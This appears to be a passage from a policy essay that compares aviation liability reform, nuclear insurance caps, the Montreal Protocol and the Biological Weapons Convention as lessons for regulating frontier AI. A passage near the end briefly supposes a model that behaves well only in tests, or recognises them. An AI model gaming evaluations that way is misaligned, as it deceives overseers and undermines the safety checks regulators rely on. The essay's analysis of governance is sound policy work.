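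The economists followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. After the law passed, older aircraft's annual chance of an accident fell by about 11% compared with that of younger aircraft. Aircraft that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same fall. The economists also repeated the test as if the law had passed in 1987 and found no such effect. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of 15%, but it was not statistically significant. Tabarrok reported in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the final version of the study put the main effect at 13.6%.

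Owners seem to have reduced accidents mainly by flying a little less and avoiding riskier flights. They retired old aircraft sooner and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok's first estimate implies about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. It is surprising that compensation mattered so much to people who were already risking their lives.

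Under the law, people injured in older aircraft lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Pilots and owners nevertheless supported it, and manufacturers that had stopped making small aircraft started again.

The study deliberately held manufacturers' designs fixed, so it does not show that holding manufacturers liable is useless. Each new aircraft still carried 18 years of liability, so manufacturers kept most of their reason to build it well. But Nelson and Drews found that liability can make a fleet more dangerous. Because new aircraft were expensive, people kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Other buyers avoided the high prices by choosing home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

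A company that uses an AI agent is like a pilot in that it decides what the agent may do and who checks its work, so it may take less care if the developer has to pay for every mistake. A hospital attacked by somebody else's agent has much less control, and shifting the loss onto it would prevent few attacks. Downloaded models are similar to home-built aircraft. If liability makes hosted models expensive, some customers will run models for which no developer takes responsibility.

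### A ceiling on nuclear damages

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the American nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that the limit helped persuade private companies to invest in nuclear power.

Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current two layers of insurance. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the layers provide about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their legal defences, which makes it easier for victims to claim.

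No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. The largest payments, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This record is weak evidence that the insurance scheme made reactors safe, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects them.

The scheme gives a reactor's owner little financial reason to protect the public from a very large accident. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $90 billion accident at one reactor from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. (Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster exceeded $90 billion.) The precaution is worth $9 million a year to society. It saves the industry and its insurers about $1.6 million a year, but saves the owner only about $16,600 in shared payments. If the reactor itself is worth $5 billion, protecting it saves the owner another $500,000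 a year, so the owner has much more reason to fear losing the reactor than having to compensate the neighbours.

Sharing the bill gives owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own inspection body, whose ratings affect what plants pay for some of their insurance. But some owners may be unable to pay their shares. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's audit office, looked at plants owned by limited liability companies, a structure that can prevent victims from claiming the parent company's assets. Owners may also spread their payments over more than six years.

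Critics call the ceiling a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear the rest of the risk. Supporters reply that victims can at least be sure of the first $16.3 billion. The ceiling weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents if the owner could have paid more, but otherwise changes little.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) regards nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Inspectors can measure a release of radiation and trace it to a reactor. With AI, insurers and victims might disagree about whether an insured event had happened, a problem that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises. If an attacker used three companies' models to shut down a power grid, they would also disagree about who should pay.

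Despite these problems, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends compulsory insurance for the largest AI developers. It would cover only catastrophes, through a specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not pay for the research. If five developers shared losses equally, each would pay a fifth of the insured cost of any accident, so each would have far more reason to check on the others than the owner of one reactor among 95 does. But each might hesitate to show its newest model to an insurer that its competitors partly own.

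If liability were capped at $20 billion, developers would pay 2% of the cost of a $1 trillion catastrophe. That cap would be reasonable only alongside safety rules strict enough to deal with the other 98%. This fits Shavell's view that regulation is better suited than liability to harms too large for anyone to pay for.

### Closing the market for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Countries have since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition by about 2066. There is good evidence that the treaty helped, because these chemicals come almost entirely from industry and scientists can measure them in the air. It is harder to tell which part of the treaty mattered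 most.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to a combination of payments and threats. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and richer countries covered the poorer ones' extra costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Substitutes also helped, because the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, and phasing out CFCs gave them a new market.

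As more countries joined the treaty, the trade ban gave the rest a stronger reason to join. Suppose a country saves $20 million a year by staying outside the treaty and earns $50 million a year from exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. If members buy a fifth of those refrigerators, staying out loses the country $10 million in sales, which is less than it saves, so it does better outside. Once members buy more than 40%, the lost sales exceed the savings and the country does better by joining.

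According to Barrett, the threat of the ban was enough, and members never had to impose it. This makes the threat's effect hard to measure. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified the treaty's later amendments faster as they opened up to trade. That fits Barrett's explanation, though other differences between countries could have contributed.

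The ban was also a gate, because a country outside the treaty that refused to change its policy would still have lost its supply of CFCs from members. The ban therefore passes the fixed-behaviour test for countries that could not make their own CFCs, and it passes the fixed-mix test because it gave governments a reason to join. Duncan Brack reports that some negotiators mainly hoped to attract members, while others wanted to stop CFC factories from moving to countries without limits.

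Brack also describes an exemption that let a country outside the treaty keep its access to trade if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it. Under the American chip rules, by contrast, a careful developer headquartered in China cannot earn access to chips. An agreement on AI could copy the exemption by letting any developer that passes inspections buy chips.

Some producers and traders evaded the treaty. Smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned chemicals had been rising for several years. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Some of the replacements for the banned chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases. Even so, Barrett cites a study that found the treaty had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate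 treaty, aimed to.

Barrett blames the Kyoto Protocol's failure partly on its penalty. A country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period, but it could refuse any new limit that wasn't generous enough to cancel the penalty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, and in 2005 they were about 30% above that target. AI developers' safety frameworks have a similar weakness, because a company about to break its own limit can change the limit.

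### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States had already announced the end of its programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate ban on biological weapons, then helped to write one.

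At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large new weapons programme, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Its scientists used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons. From 1974, an apparently civilian agency called Biopreparat ran much of the work, with 30,000 to 40,000 staff. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

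This is discouraging for states that want to rely on whistleblowers. If Biopreparat had 30,000 employees throughout those 15 years, it produced one defector of this kind for every 450,000 years of work. At that rate, a secret laboratory with 1,000 staff would operate for an average of 450 years before anyone exposed it. The Soviet Union made it unusually hard to leave, so exposure would come much sooner in an open society, but the states most likely to cheat may not be open.

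There is little evidence that the Biological Weapons Convention reduced the danger. Biological attacks in war have been rare since it took effect in 1975, but they were also rare in the decades before, apart from Japan's attacks on China. The treaty costs very little to run. It did not stop the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, but it may have made these weapons less respectable, which would help explain why the Soviet Union hid the programme. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future*, Russia has never properly declared the programme's end and now denies that it existed.

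The convention now has 189 members but still has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Members negotiated over compliance and verification, among other subjects, in August 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* reports that they had five days of talks left to finish their recommendations for a 2027 conference.

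Inspecting laboratories is difficult because equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. AI developers could raise both objections to data centre inspections.

### Would the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

Sulphur trading and the Montreal Protocol reduced harm the most. In both cases, outsiders could measure what companies or countries did, the actors could afford to change, substitutes were available, and cheats were likely to be caught. The biological weapons ban had no reliable way to measure conduct or detect cheating. Frontier AI meets each of the four conditions only in part.

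Regulators can measure much of what AI developers do, including how much computing power a training run used, whether the developer carried out a required test, and how quickly it reported an incident. A measure can be useful without capturing the harm perfectly. Congress limited sulphur dioxide to protect lakes and forests, and the limit turned out to save many human lives. But in the 1970s, power plants met local limits on air pollution by building tall chimneys that spread it further away, and a model that behaves well only in tests meets its limits in much the same way. Penalties are therefore easier to justify for a missing test or a late report than for a poor score on a test that the model may have recognised.

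The largest developers can also pay for serious accidents. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, about the most that insurers would cover for one company. In mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets worth hundreds of billions, so they could have paid it. Many start-ups could not have, and OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid only if investors put in more money. OpenAI has since grown to about $50 billion in annual revenue, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), although it still loses money.

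Even Alphabet could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, and a person who misuses a downloaded model may have almost nothing. Ordinary insurance would not cover the shortfall, because it excludes warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout also argues that inability to pay is not the main problem. Solvent developers may still take too little care because they are racing for market share and their founders are overconfident. Liability can therefore influence large developers' decisions about accidents costing up to tens of billions of dollars, but other policies must supplement it if developers stand to gain more from the race than they would lose in damages.

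For many everyday uses, buyers could switch to a safer AI system as easily as they switched to refrigerators without CFCs. A shop that wants help with its accounts does not need an agent that can break into computers. The developers of risky models could also sell the safer ones, as the makers of CFCs sold the replacements. But ozone damage was a side effect that refrigerator buyers did not want, whereas some AI customers want the ability that makes a system dangerous. Security companies need models that can find flaws in software, and criminals want the same ability. In a race, a safer model that arrives three months late may not be an acceptable substitute either.

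Governments could make substitutes cheaper by paying for safety research. Trout expects developers to spend too little on it because the costs come first and rivals share the benefits. The Montreal Protocol's fund is a useful model because it paid countries to adopt replacements they might not have bought themselves.

Detection is most promising for large training runs, which investigators might find from a distance, much as air samples led scientists to the banned CFCs in China. Employees of AI companies also speak publicly about their concerns far more freely than Soviet weapons scientists could. But a developer that secretly used a finished model to design a more dangerous successor would be much harder to catch, and the breach could stay hidden for years, as the work at Biopreparat did.

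Someone other than the cheat must also be willing to impose the penalty. Barrett cites American steel tariffs that broke world trade rules. In 2003, the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election that Florida's votes could decide. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. A country that supplies chips could make a similar threat against a state that broke an AI agreement, provided its chip makers could afford to lose the sales.
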